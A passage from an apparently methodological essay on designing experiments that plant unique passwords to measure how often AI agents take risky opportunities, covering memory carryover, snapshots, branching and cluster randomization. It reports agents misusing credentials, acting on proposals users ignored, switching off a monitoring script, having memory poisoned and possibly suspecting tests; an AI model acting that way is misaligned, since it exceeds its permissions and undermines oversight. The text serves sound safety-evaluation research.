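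Lin and Qian define the effect over a longer window as the effect of one treatment followed by no others until the window ends. Their estimator drops windows that contain another treatment and gives the rest more weight. With a 40-step window, about 96% of windows remain at an injection rate of 0.001, but only about 68% remain at 0.01.

Unique passwords show which opportunity an agent took, but they don't prevent an earlier one from changing its behavior. Studies of ordinary task errors suggest that such changes could go either way:

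- *More errors.* *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines self-conditioning, in which an agent's earlier mistakes lead to further ones. By the researchers' rough estimate, 48% of failures on the household simulation ALFWorld looked like this, as did 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 20% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants.
- *Better recovery.* *When to Intervene?* (2026) looks at agents that had already recovered from one error in a task. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Some of this gap may arise because certain types of error are easier to recover from every time.

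Neither study measured risky actions. An agent that declined one planted password might be more willing to decline the next, or it might continue whatever habit it had formed.

#### Late steps come from long episodes

Every episode in the invented company has 50 steps, but real tasks vary in length. Suppose half the episodes have 20 steps and half have 80, and uptake is 1% at every step of the short ones and 3% at every step of the long ones. An experimenter would measure 2% over the first 20 steps and 3% afterwards, because only the long episodes continue past step 20. Agents would seem to become more likely to take opportunities as they work, although uptake is constant within each kind of episode.

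Long episodes also count for more in an average over steps. They contain 80% of the steps, so the average over steps is 2.6%, while the average over episodes is 2%. Similarly, students with more practice sessions counted for more in the trial by Louie and colleagues, which made a random draw each time a student started a session, for a total of 1 to 14 draws per student.

#### Uptake changes which steps remain

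An earlier opportunity can also affect which later steps are eligible. Klasnja and colleagues expected this in HeartSteps, because people the app helped would often be out walking when the next suggestion was due, and people it annoyed would turn suggestions off. An agent that has become cautious about passwords may stop opening configuration files, and a security monitor may end an episode as soon as the agent uses a password.

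Suppose agents take an opportunity 20% of the time in 10% of episodes and never in the rest, for an average of 2%. If uptake ends the episode, the risky 10% make up only 8.2% of the episodes that survive a first encounter, so uptake on a second encounter falls to about 1.6%. The decline looks like learning, but it happens only because some of the risky episodes have ended. Recording eligibility shows the experimenter that the population has changed, but the estimate for late steps still describes only the episodes that lasted.

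### What a low rate can and cannot cure

The simplest remedy is to inject rarely. Qian and colleagues recommend something similar when a health app has no natural moments to intervene, namely very frequent decision points with a low probability at each. At a rate of 0.001, the probability that a 50-step episode contains no opportunity is 0.999^50, or 95.1%, and the probability that it contains exactly one is

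50 × 0.001 × 0.999^49 = 4.76%.

About 4.9% of episodes therefore contain at least one opportunity, and about 0.12% contain two or more. In a week of 20,000 episodes, that is about 976 and 24 episodes, respectively.

The next table compares three rates under the assumptions that each workgroup's store starts the week clean and that agents encounter every opportunity and immediately write a note about it.

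| Rate per step | Injections a week | Episodes with two or more | Injections that follow another in the same episode | Injections that follow another in the same workgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.001% | 0.2% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.12% | 2.4% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 8.9% | 21% | 99.6% |

A low rate nearly eliminates carryover between opportunities in an agent's context. It does little to reduce carryover through shared memory, because an episode contains only 50 steps while a workgroup's store collects notes from 25,000 steps a week. At a rate of 0.001, each workgroup has about 25 encounters a week, and only the first happens with no notes from earlier encounters in the store. If every note is a warning that lowers uptake from 2% to 0.5% for all planted passwords, the study's average uptake will be about 0.56%.

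At a rate of 0.0001, the average would still be only about 1.05%, and the experimenter could expect one uptake a week. To make repeats as rare in the stores as they are in episodes at 0.001, the experimenter would have to cut the rate from 0.001 by a factor of 500, which would leave two injections a week across the whole company.

### One opportunity per episode

An experimenter can rule out repeats within an episode by allowing at most one opportunity in each. The software selects 5% of episodes when they begin, then places the password at one of the 50 steps, chosen at random. The injections still cover early and late steps, but comparing them would take a long time because the first ten steps of all episodes would receive about 200 injections a week and yield about 4 uptakes.

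Although the password appears at a random step, the randomization unit is now the episode. One draw assigns all 50 steps and has 51 possible results, because the opportunity can go to any one step or to none. If the password goes to step 10, the other 49 steps cannot receive one, so the steps are not independent trials. Steps 11 to 50 are also poor controls, because the password is already in context. Sävje and colleagues warned about designs like this, in which one unit's assignment constrains another's.

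The analysis should therefore have one row per episode. The outcome is whether the agent used the password at any time before the episode ended, so there is also no need to choose a window. The step number describes the version of the opportunity, as does the directory containing the password.

In studies of health apps, Qian and colleagues randomize repeatedly to learn when a prompt works, and once per person to compare strategies that run for the whole study. Their trial of a weight-maintenance program, BariFit, randomized each activity suggestion separately and the method of setting step goals once per person. An injection study could similarly draw once per episode for the password and at every step for something that leaves little trace, such as a short delay in a tool's reply.

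Choosing the position is harder when the episode's length isn't known in advance. If the software picks a random step from 1 to 80, three-quarters of the selected episodes that last only 20 steps will end before the password appears. The experimenter should count these as selected but not reached, because dropping them would leave mostly long episodes in the injected group. Alternatively, the software can inject at each step with a probability of 0.001 and stop after the first injection. That works for any length but gives an 80-step episode a 7.7% chance of an opportunity and a 20-step episode only 2.0%, so the analysis again needs weights.

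With the second method and 50-step episodes, the limit removes only about 24 of the 1,000 weekly injections, all of them repeats. It therefore hardly changes what agents write down, and each workgroup's store still receives about 24 notes a week.

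## When is an episode a safe unit?

Randomizing by episode is safe only if nothing written in one episode can be read in another episode whose outcome the experimenter counts, so the notes that agents leave in shared stores are a problem.

This condition covers more than memory entries. If an agent finds a planted password and commits a code change with the comment "removed exposed password", that comment can warn the next agent as well as a note could. Shared caches, package services and public websites can also break the condition. Notes that agents wrote before the study can stay, because no random draw influenced them.

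Wiping a shared store before each episode isn't enough if 25 agents use it at once, because one agent could write a warning while another is halfway through its task. Each measured episode therefore needs a private copy of the store.

### How far a few warnings move the estimate

Suppose the experimenter ignores this condition in the invented company and injects opportunities into 5% of episodes. Each workgroup then has 25 encounters a week if agents find every planted password. As before, uptake is 2% when the store is clean and 0.5% once it contains a warning.

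In the worst case, the first encounter leaves a warning that every later agent reads. One encounter then has an uptake probability of 2% and the other 24 have 0.5%, so the average is

(1 × 2% + 24 × 0.5%) / 25 = 14% / 25 = 0.56%.

Across the 40 workgroups, the experimenter would expect 5.6 uptakes from 1,000 encounters instead of 20.

Agents may write about only some of what they find. Suppose each encounter leaves a warning with probability 0.1. The store is still clean at the k-th encounter if none of the k − 1 earlier ones left a warning, which has probability 0.9^(k − 1). Adding these probabilities gives the expected number of encounters with a clean store:

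1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + ... + 0.9^24 = (1 − 0.9^25) / 0.1 = 9.28.

The other 15.72 encounters come after a warning, so average uptake is

(9.28 × 2% + 15.72 × 0.5%) / 25 = 1.06%.

Even though nine in ten encounters leave no warning, the study reports only about half the true rate.

The next table shows what happens if the experimenter clears the stores at different intervals.

| Encounters per workgroup between resets | Uptake if every encounter leaves a warning | Uptake if one in ten does |
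|---|---|---|
| 1 (reset after every encounter) | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.80% | 1.73% |
| 25 (weekly reset) | 0.56% | 1.06% |
| 100 (no reset in four weeks) | 0.52% | 0.65% |

Without any reset, four weeks would produce 4,000 encounters and, in the one-in-ten case, about 26 uptakes. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 1.0%, which excludes the true 2%. A longer study would narrow the interval but move the estimate further from 2%.

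### What leftover memory did to a real evaluation

Son, Han and colleagues (2026) found this kind of contamination in their own tests, reported in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*. They studied a system in which several agents answer questions together and save their reasoning as *traces*. When a new question arrives, the system looks for traces of similar questions and adds them to the prompt. The researchers wanted to know whether this memory improved the answers.

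The system was run repeatedly on the same questions, and its stored traces were not cleared between runs. In one run, all 100 questions had a stored trace from earlier runs, so the system could look up its previous conclusions. The store held 48,915 traces covering 2,856 questions.

The scores showed signs of this. Son and colleagues grouped runs that used the same code and the same sample of questions, then put the runs in each group in chronological order. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, scores rose from each run to the next in all 6 groups. Each group had only two or three runs, but if order made no difference, this would happen about 6 times in 10,000.

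On a second dataset, whose questions share fewer names, scores rose throughout in only 1 of 4 groups. A repeated run could find its own old answers on both datasets, so traces from related questions may also have helped on MuSiQue.

Clearing the traces before each run lowered the score on one dataset by more than a fifth, from 0.2949 to 0.2282. The leftover traces had inflated the score, and researchers are less likely to look for an error that makes their system seem better. Resets also made repeated runs more consistent, reducing the standard deviation on two datasets from about 0.05 to 0.003 and 0.007.

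#### Why the reset removed what memory was meant to supply

With the traces under control, Son and colleagues compared the system with and without memory on eight datasets, using about 100 questions from each. Memory raised accuracy by 0.015 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.046), so they detected no benefit. Even that difference is doubtful, because the runs with memory always came first and the runs without it had more technical failures (23 against 7). Leaving out the failed questions reduces the difference to 0.003.

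The researchers argue that the test's structure made this result almost inevitable. Each question comes with its own evidence, and nothing learned from one question is supposed to help with another. The reset removes the system's earlier answers to the same question, as a fair comparison requires, and leaves only traces of other questions from the current run.

To see how much remained, they reconstructed the retrieval rule for six of the datasets. The rule could retrieve something for only 24% of questions, and some of those matches came from instructions that every question shared. For questions where retrieval was possible, the estimated effect was −0.012, with an interval from −0.073 to 0.046, which is too wide to tell whether memory helps.

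They conclude that when memory improves results on a benchmark of independent questions, the improvement is more likely to be an artifact than real. Their evidence comes from one system and one team, and concerns accuracy rather than risky actions.

An experimenter who resets everything before each episode of an injection study measures agents with no accumulated memory. If those agents take up 2% of the injected opportunities, deployed agents with months of notes could still have a higher or lower rate. Finding no difference between agents with and without memory would also mean little if the reset had left nothing relevant to retrieve. The experimenter needs to remove the traces of the experiment while keeping the memory of ordinary work.

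Son and colleagues also recommend querying the store with the test questions before a run, since any match means contamination. An injection study could search it for the planted passwords and the names of the files that contain them. A second check confirms that retrieval happens when memory is on and stops when it is off. In the team's earlier comparisons, the system wrote traces but never read them, so both conditions ran without memory.

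### Starting with empty memory

The simplest way to meet the condition is to give every measured episode an empty memory and fresh copies of the files. The resulting uptake rate describes newly installed agents well, but there is evidence that ordinary, harmless memories change how often agents take risky actions.

In one experiment from *Remembering More, Risking More*, the researchers put unique strings into an agent's configuration and credential files. They counted a violation whenever one of these strings appeared in the agent's reply, a file it wrote, or its tool log. Before each of 20 coding tasks, they filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated developer conversations.

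In all seven combinations of model and platform, violations became more frequent as memory grew. GPT-5.4's rate reached 10% (2 of 20 tasks) on one platform and 30% (6 of 20) on the other, and no agent flagged the exposure. With so few tasks, the increase is better established than its size.

Memory can also make an agent treat a suggestion as an instruction. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations in which an assistant proposes a standing rule, such as accepting every invitation when the user's calendar is free. The user either agrees or changes the subject, and months later the same invitation arrives in both cases. In two complete personal-agent systems, switching memory on made agents 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to act on a proposal that the user had ignored. When the systems retained an ignored proposal, they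 usually stored it as a confirmed fact.

An experimenter who tested such agents with empty memory would underestimate their risky behavior, but would overestimate it in agents whose notes mostly advise caution.

### Restoring a snapshot before each episode

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of an agent's state. The experimenter can take a snapshot of every workgroup's store before the first injection, start each measured episode from its own copy, and discard whatever the agent writes. The agent then has months of ordinary notes but never reads anything written during another measured episode.

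*Remembering More, Risking More* uses snapshots of this kind. The researchers built an agent's memory from the first part of a stream of interactions, froze it, and ran a fixed set of test requests without saving any results to memory. They then repeated this with longer parts of the stream.

An earlier test showed why they kept the requests fixed. An agent worked through 1,867 emails from the archive of Enron, an energy company then close to collapse. Violations accumulated whether or not the agent had memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive. Counting violations over time would have led them to attribute to memory an increase that the emails caused.

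With snapshots, the experimenter in the invented company gets 1,000 first encounters in one week instead of at least 25 weeks, and can expect 20 uptakes. No agent collects several planted passwords in its memory, so the notes cannot reveal the experiment.

These encounters still start from only 40 stores. If an old note in one store makes agents careless, it may affect all 25 encounters from that store. An experimenter who wants to generalize to other workgroups should therefore treat each workgroup as one cluster when computing the confidence interval.

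Snapshots also go out of date. After a month, an agent's notes may refer to files that colleagues have since moved or deleted. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) creates such mismatches on purpose by saving the state and then making a hidden change before the agent acts on its memory. An injection study would have them by accident unless the experimenter took new snapshots, either from workgroups that never receive injections or from memory divided between the experimental groups.

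Restoring an old snapshot is much more reliable than asking agents to forget the experiment. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced malicious instructions into agents' memories during ordinary tasks and later asked the agents to repair their memories. In 56.1% of the cases where the instruction had taken hold, the agents removed or neutralized the malicious content and kept all the required legitimate entries. An experimenter with direct access to the store could probably do better, but would still have to find every summary derived from the original note.

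In the same benchmark, the researchers also used snapshots to run the repair test and a test of harmful behavior on independent copies of the same poisoned memory, so neither test could affect the other.

### Branching one episode into two

With *branching*, the experimenter starts two copies of an episode from the same state and adds the opportunity to only one. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies of agents, does this by replaying recorded actions up to the branching point. Both branches then have the same history, and every agent resumes with the memory it had at that point.

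In the invented company, the live episode could serve as the copy without an opportunity. For a random 5% of episodes, the experimenter would run a second copy in a sandbox that contains a planted password. This adds 1,000 episodes to the usual 20,000, or 5% more computing. An agent that misuses the password does no damage, and the company keeps the work from the live copy. The experimenter can also branch at step 30 of an episode, so the first 29 steps are the same in both copies.

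The copy without a password is useful for measuring outcomes other than uptake, such as whether finding a password makes the agent abandon its task. But a single pair is weak evidence, because the two copies can differ by chance. If each copy independently completes a task 70% of the time, only one will complete it in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even when the opportunity has no effect.

Running several copies from one state helps separate a real effect from chance. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates alarms for robots, starts with 4 branches from each saved state and expands to 16 when the result is close to the decision threshold.

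Spreading extra runs across many states gives a more precise estimate of average uptake, but repeating runs from the same state is better for finding the dangerous states. Suppose uptake is 20% from a tenth of all states and zero from the rest, for an average of 2%. One run from each of 1,000 states would estimate that average with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.55 points for four runs from each of 250 states. Sixteen runs from a state with 20% uptake would show at least one uptake about 97% of the time.

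Episodes still need to be selected at random for branching. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that a branch from a frozen state does not prove causation by itself, and that researchers still have to state their randomization, repetitions and possible confounders. If the experimenter branched only the episodes that looked interesting, the uptake rate would apply only to episodes of that kind.

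### Does the copy behave like the original?

Snapshots and branches are valid only if a restored agent behaves as it would have without the interruption. Files and running programs have to be restored together. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only the files roll back, a running program may still hold file contents in memory that are no longer on disk.

Their system saves both in about 11 milliseconds and restores them in about 2. Slower methods would also work for an injection study. In their tests, copying the files and replaying the agent's earlier actions took 14.2 seconds, so 1,000 restorations would take about four hours of machine time.

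External services are a greater obstacle because nobody can roll back an email that an agent has sent. The copy needs simulated services, which may make the agent more likely to suspect a test.

A snapshot can also omit something without anyone noticing. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in an environment where tools failed at random and a fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

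The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tools failed. When the researchers saved and restored this position, the copies matched the original in all 24 states. Comparing the copies only with each other had hidden the problem, because they all lacked the same information. Comparing final grades would have hidden it too, because the grades never differed.

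To estimate average uptake, an experimenter needs copies that take opportunities as often as the original agents would. The copies don't have to replay the same random events exactly, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp note may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers. A login session missing from the copies would be more serious, since a planted password might not work without it. The experimenter can check for such omissions by running ordinary tasks both live and from snapshots, then comparing how often agents succeed, which files they open and how many steps they take.

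Editing a snapshot can also create a situation that would never have arisen naturally. Suppose an agent found a planted password, wrote a warning and moved the file. If the experimenter deletes only the warning, the next agent starts with a moved file and no record of why it was moved. Using a snapshot from before the first injection avoids this.

### When state runs on from task to task

Some evaluations deliberately let the effects of one task reach the next. In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) tested agents with and without this carryover on 304 software bugs arranged in 100 chains, where later bugs involve code that earlier fixes changed. They averaged the results over seven models and three ways of managing context.

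| What the agent starts with | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Correct human fixes for all earlier bugs, and a fresh conversation | 58.9% |
| The agent's own earlier changes, and a fresh conversation | 36.5% |
| The agent's own earlier changes, and the previous conversation | 36.9% |

Restarting the conversation made almost no difference when the agent's changes remained in the files. So an experimenter who clears the memory store but doesn't reset the codebase may remove only a small part of the carryover.

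The 22-point gap measures how much worse the agent does when it works with its own imperfect changes instead of correct ones. It may be somewhat inflated because Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which a model could fix more than half the bugs when it started from correct code.

*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that follows 20 simulated users through 25 sessions each. It carries the assistant's memory and the state of its applications from one session to the next, without ever restoring them or correcting mistakes. Failures involving the connection between a user's circumstances and the procedure the assistant should follow made up 59.8% of all failures in early sessions and 72.9% in late ones.

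Such a test can show how an assistant performs as its own errors build up over a long period. An evaluation that restores a snapshot before every session would miss this. But late sessions also contain different tasks and depend on older information, so the rise cannot be attributed to accumulated errors alone. The 500 sessions also come from only 20 histories, so they are not independent trials.

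Earlier actions can also distort the count of later ones. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), users told agents a fact and asked them not to act on it yet, but some agents processed refunds immediately. Later tests of whether these agents remembered the fact then appeared successful because the refunds already existed. The researchers therefore counted a success only if the required change happened during the tested episode. Out of 9,940 episodes, 22 began with the change already made, which counted as failures.

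If one agent switched off a monitoring script the day before, another agent cannot switch it off again, so an injection study should count such cases as neither uptake nor refusal.

*MemAudit* (2026) lets memory persist across all of one user's tasks and resets it before the next user, so tasks can influence one another only within the same user's history. An experimenter studying how uptake changes as agents gain experience could similarly let memory persist across each agent's tasks and, if that memory is private, treat the agent's whole history as one unit.

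## When should agent instances be randomized singly, and when in groups?

If each agent's memory is private, the agent instance is a sound randomization unit, because whatever the agent remembers from one task can affect only its own later tasks. If an agent saves a note about a password planted on Monday, the note may change what it does on Tuesday, but both days belong to the same unit, so the note can't affect the control group. The analysis then has one row per agent.

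However, only an agent's first encounter is free of earlier traces. Suppose the experimenter in the invented company gives 50 of the 1,000 agents a new password in each of their 20 weekly episodes, and every agent writes itself a warning after the first one. If uptake is 2% at the first encounter and 0.5% at each of the other 19, the average is 0.58%, or about 6 uptakes in 1,000 encounters. Planting one password for each of the 1,000 agents would also produce 1,000 encounters, but all would be first encounters, and the expected number of uptakes would be 20. If the experimenter also wants to know how injection affects other outcomes, planting passwords for only 500 agents leaves the other 500 as a control group.

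An agent's memory is private only if the agent shares none of the places where information persists. The tianpan.co blog post *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* (2026) lists several that teams overlook when comparing two versions of an agent: stored conversations, user profiles, caches that return earlier answers word for word, document indexes and records of failed attempts. AWS advises customers to divide agent memory by session, user, customer organization, agent or group, and lists sharing it by default as a common mistake. Experimenters should therefore check how a system is configured before treating its agents as separate.

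### How a colleague's notes reach the control group

Suppose the experimenter in the invented company gives each agent an injected password independently with a probability of 5%. A control agent shares its workgroup's store with 24 colleagues, so the probability that at least one of them receives a password is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71%. Most control agents can therefore read notes by an agent that received one.

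This shrinks the measured effect on other outcomes, as in the earlier table of direct and indirect effects. If reading or writing a warning halves an agent's weekly probability of taking a natural risky action, from 4% to 2%, control agents would average about 2.6%. The experimenter would measure an effect of 0.6 percentage points instead of the true 2 points.

A note can change what a colleague's agent does even if it isn't written as a warning. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve several users from one shared memory. In their example, one user asks how many patients there were "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent stores the exchange. When another user asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent silently applies the first user's definition and gives a wrong answer.

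The researchers wrote harmless conventions of this kind and paired each with up to three related tasks that the agent could complete correctly without the convention. They then ran every task with and without the earlier exchange in the shared store. A single stored exchange changed the result in 60% and 71% of runs on two sets of hospital records, and in 57% of runs in a simulated Slack workspace. These rates don't show how often ordinary notes affect colleagues, because the researchers chose pairs that were likely to interfere and ran the agents on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

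Similarity between tasks probably makes this worse. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarizes research in which agents often produced a similar result when their current task closely resembled a retrieved record. So if two agents in a workgroup maintain similar scripts, the second is more likely to repeat what the first did with a password, whether the first reported it or used it.

### Drawing the graph and cutting it

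*Cluster randomization* gives the same assignment to all agents that can affect one another. The experimenter draws a graph in which each agent is a point and a link joins two agents if either can read what the other writes. Access permissions show which links are possible, and logs of file reads, messages and cache use show how heavily agents use them. The experimenter then divides the graph into groups with as few links between them as possible and makes one random draw per group.

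In *Graph Cluster Randomization*, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013) developed this method for social networks to compare a world where everyone has a new feature with one where no one does. A person gives direct evidence about the first world only if their surroundings resemble it. Under the paper's simplest condition, the person and all of their neighbors must have the feature.

If the experimenter treats each agent independently with probability p, the probability that an agent and all d of its neighbors are treated is p^(d + 1). For an agent with 24 neighbors and p = 1/2, that is about 1 in 34 million. If the experimenter randomizes groups instead, the probability is p^s, where s is the number of groups that contain the agent or any of its neighbors. An agent that reads only its own workgroup's memory store has s = 1, so the probability is 1/2. If it also reads a second workgroup's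 store, the probability falls to 1/4.

Because the estimator divides each outcome by this probability, rare cases get very large weights and make the estimate very imprecise. Ugander and colleagues proved that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of neighbors when people are randomized singly. With well-chosen groups, it grows only linearly, provided that the number of people within reach doesn't jump too sharply with each additional link. A coordinator that every agent reads undermines this condition, since any agent can then reach the whole company in two links.

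Groups can also be too large. Ugander and colleagues worked out the variance for a ring in which each member has two neighbors and half the groups receive the treatment. Up to a common factor, it is 7.5 for single members and

c/2 + 2 + 4/c

for blocks of c members, where c is at least 2. Blocks of three, the size of one member's neighborhood, give the lowest value, 4.8. With blocks of ten the variance is back up to 7.4, almost as high as with single members.

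Randomizing whole groups is right for measuring the effect of something every agent in a group receives, such as a notice about monitoring next to every stored password. To measure how often agents use a planted password the first time they encounter one, the experimenter should still plant only one in each selected group, because an agent that found a later one could already have read another agent's note about the first.

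#### A large test on a video platform

*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes cluster randomization at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The researchers linked users according to how much those users followed, messaged and shared with one another. Their algorithm starts with every user in a separate cluster and repeatedly moves users to the neighboring cluster where they have the most links, relative to what chance would produce. It penalizes clusters that grow past half the maximum size, then splits any that are still too large by removing their most weakly connected members. This produced 73,340 clusters from about 370 million users.

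The company then tested the same changes, meant to encourage people to share videos, in two parallel experiments. One randomized users and the other randomized clusters.

| | Users randomized | Clusters randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that stayed in the sender's experimental group | 49.7% | 90.4% |
| Estimated increase in the number of shares | 7.8% | 26.6% |
| Estimated increase in the proportion of users who shared | 5.0% | 14.8% |

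People who receive a video often send one back. When users were randomized, about half of the recipients counted in the first row were in the control group. Their replies raised that group's sharing and hid part of the effect.

Nobody knows the true effect on the platform, so the gap between 7.8% and 26.6% does not prove the higher figure is correct. The 90.4% also leaves out shares to people outside the two groups being compared. Only 44.7% of all shares on the platform stayed within a cluster, so many treated users' contacts had not received the changes, and even 26.6% may be too low.

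In simulations, where Min and colleagues knew the true effect, clusters reduced the bias by 87–89%. Every treated neighbor added the same expected amount to a user's outcome, so a small leak caused a small bias. Agents may respond differently, because a single warning can be enough to change what an agent does. If an agent reads ten notes about stray passwords, and each has a 10% chance of coming from a group with the opposite assignment, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. Groups that keep 90% of reading within the group may therefore protect far fewer than 90% of the agents, so there is reason to test for leakage before relying on them.

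### What grouping costs

Agents in one workgroup tend to have similar outcomes because they share a codebase, tools and notes. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same group, and let m be the number of agents per group. If each outcome has variance σ², the variance of the group's average is

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for m independent agents. The expression in brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which the correlation inflates that variance. With 25 agents per group and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2, so 1,000 agents provide as much information as about 455 independent ones (1,000/2.2).

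| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent agents | Standard error if uptake is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.44 points |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 455 | 0.66 points |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 172 | 1.07 points |
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 2.21 points |

The value of m is the number of outcomes the experimenter counts in each group, which may be much larger than the number of agents. Suppose the experimenter gets 1,000 encounters by selecting 2 workgroups and planting a password in all 500 of each group's weekly episodes. With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.05, or about 26, so the 1,000 encounters give as much information as about 38 independent ones. They would give as much as about 455 if they were spread over all 40 workgroups, with 25 in each. Adding groups is therefore usually better than collecting more encounters from the same ones.

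Data on past behavior can recover some of the lost precision. Min and colleagues used data from before the experiment to predict each group's results, then subtracted the predictable part. This reduced the variance by 94% for one measure of whether users returned to the app. A company could similarly use each workgroup's earlier rate of tool errors or natural risky actions. This will help less with uptake, since agents have no history of responding to planted passwords.

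#### When the bias is worth the precision

In *Causal clustering*, Viviano, Lei and colleagues (2023) treat the choice between randomizing agents singly and in groups as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Like Ugander and colleagues, they want to compare treating every agent with treating none. Let φ be the most that the assignments of an agent's neighbors can change its outcome. The worst-case bias is then φ times the average share of an agent's neighbors outside its group. This share is 1 when agents are randomized singly and 0 when they are randomized in fully separate workgroups.

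They find that, in the worst case, the variance is proportional to the sum of the squared group sizes. That sum is 1,000 for 1,000 single agents and 25,000 for 40 workgroups of 25. This 25-fold increase matches the last row of the table, where ρ = 1. Unequal groups increase the sum further. With 20 workgroups of 45 agents and 20 of 5, it would be 41,000.

Suppose half the agents receive the notice about monitoring, and 4% of agents would otherwise take a natural risky action in a week. If agents are randomized singly, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 1.24 percentage points. If colleagues' notes about the notice can change an agent's probability of taking such an action by up to 2 points, the worst-case total error, which combines bias and random error, is √(1.24² + 2²), or about 2.4 points. Randomizing workgroups removes the bias but multiplies the variance by the design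 effect, so the error is 1.8 points if ρ = 0.05 and 3.0 points if ρ = 0.2.

Groups are therefore the better choice in the first case and single agents in the second. The two designs break even at a spillover of about 1.4 points when ρ = 0.05 and 2.7 points when ρ = 0.2. With four times as many workgroups, both thresholds would halve, because a larger study reduces random error but not bias. A small pilot may therefore do better with single agents even if the main study should use groups.

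### Shared context can make agents decide alike

An experimenter can estimate ρ from old logs, but ρ may change when agents in a group start reading the same text. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, show how strong this effect can be. They asked agents in groups of four, who could not communicate, to each decide whether to participate in something. The goal was for about a third of each group to take part. Each prompt contained an identifier, a long string of random digits and letters unrelated to the task.

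When each agent had its own identifier, groups of four GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash agents did about as well as if every agent had chosen independently at random. When all four had the same identifier, the average participation rate hardly changed, but 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% and 22% that independent choices would have produced. The models tended to treat the identifier as a number and participate if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range, so agents that saw the same identifier usually made the same choice.

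Ezaki and colleagues scored each group by the squared distance between its participation rate and one third. With a shared identifier, this loss was 3.5 to 3.8 times the loss expected from independent choices. For groups of four, the design effect is 1 + 3ρ, where ρ is the within-group correlation, so ρ would be about 0.83 to 0.93. In workgroups of 25 with a correlation that high, 1,000 agents would provide only as much information as 43 to 48 independent ones.

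The agents did not influence one another, so this is correlation rather than interference. Identical prompts alone were not enough to cause it. Without any identifier, GPT-6 Sol's groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance. Telling the agents to choose randomly and independently helped only partly, since 61% and 69% of groups sharing an identifier were still unanimous.

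A planted password probably produces less extreme agreement than this task, which called for something like a coin toss and so gave the models a reason to look for a source of randomness. Each agent also made a single decision without tools or memory. GPT-6 Luna's groups agreed much less often, with 33% unanimous. Still, a project number or task template that appears in every prompt of a workgroup could push its agents toward the same decision. If the text appears in every prompt in the company, the similarity extends across workgroups, and a ρ that compares agents within and between groups will not reveal it.

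### Dividing the memory instead

An experimenter can also keep individual agents as the randomization unit and change what each one reads. Companies that test recommendation algorithms have experience with this, because the algorithms learn from users' behavior and often share a pool of data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues use the term *symbiosis bias* for the error that arises when each algorithm's performance depends on data its competitor generated (*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, 2023).

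Agents that share a store can produce the same error. Suppose a company compares two model versions, and both take 2% of opportunities when the store is clean and 0.5% after reading a warning. The old version always writes a warning after an encounter, and the new one never does. If each version ran in a separate company, uptake would soon fall to 0.5% for the old version and stay at 2% for the new one. If they share a store, both will take about 0.5%, and the company will see no difference between them.

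Brennan and colleagues compare three designs that reduce this error. Each has a counterpart for agents.

| Design | Recommendation algorithms | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster-randomized | Users with similar tastes get the same algorithm | Each workgroup gets one assignment and keeps its own store |
| Data-diverted | Each algorithm learns only from its own users | Agents read only entries by agents with the same assignment |
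| Co-diverted | Users and items are both split, and each user sees only items from one half | Agents and codebases are both split, so the two groups never open the same files |

A simple model shows when each works best. Let g_0 and g_1 be how much an entry written under version 0 or version 1 improves the results of whoever uses it, and let W be the average amount users learn from one another. Let s be the share of this learning that crosses cluster boundaries. If half the users get each version and entries help both versions equally, the bias is approximately:

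- single users, shared data: W × (g_0 − g_1)
- clusters: s × W × (g_0 − g_1)
- divided data: ½ × W × (g_0 − g_1)

Dividing the data leaves some bias because each version learns from only half as much, and the version that learns more from its entries loses more. Clusters leave less bias if less than half of the learning crosses their boundaries. For example, if agents get 20% of what they read from other workgroups, clusters leave 20% of the original bias, while dividing the data leaves 50%. Co-diversion adds another term to the bias from dividing the data, because one version may also suffer more from having half as many items.

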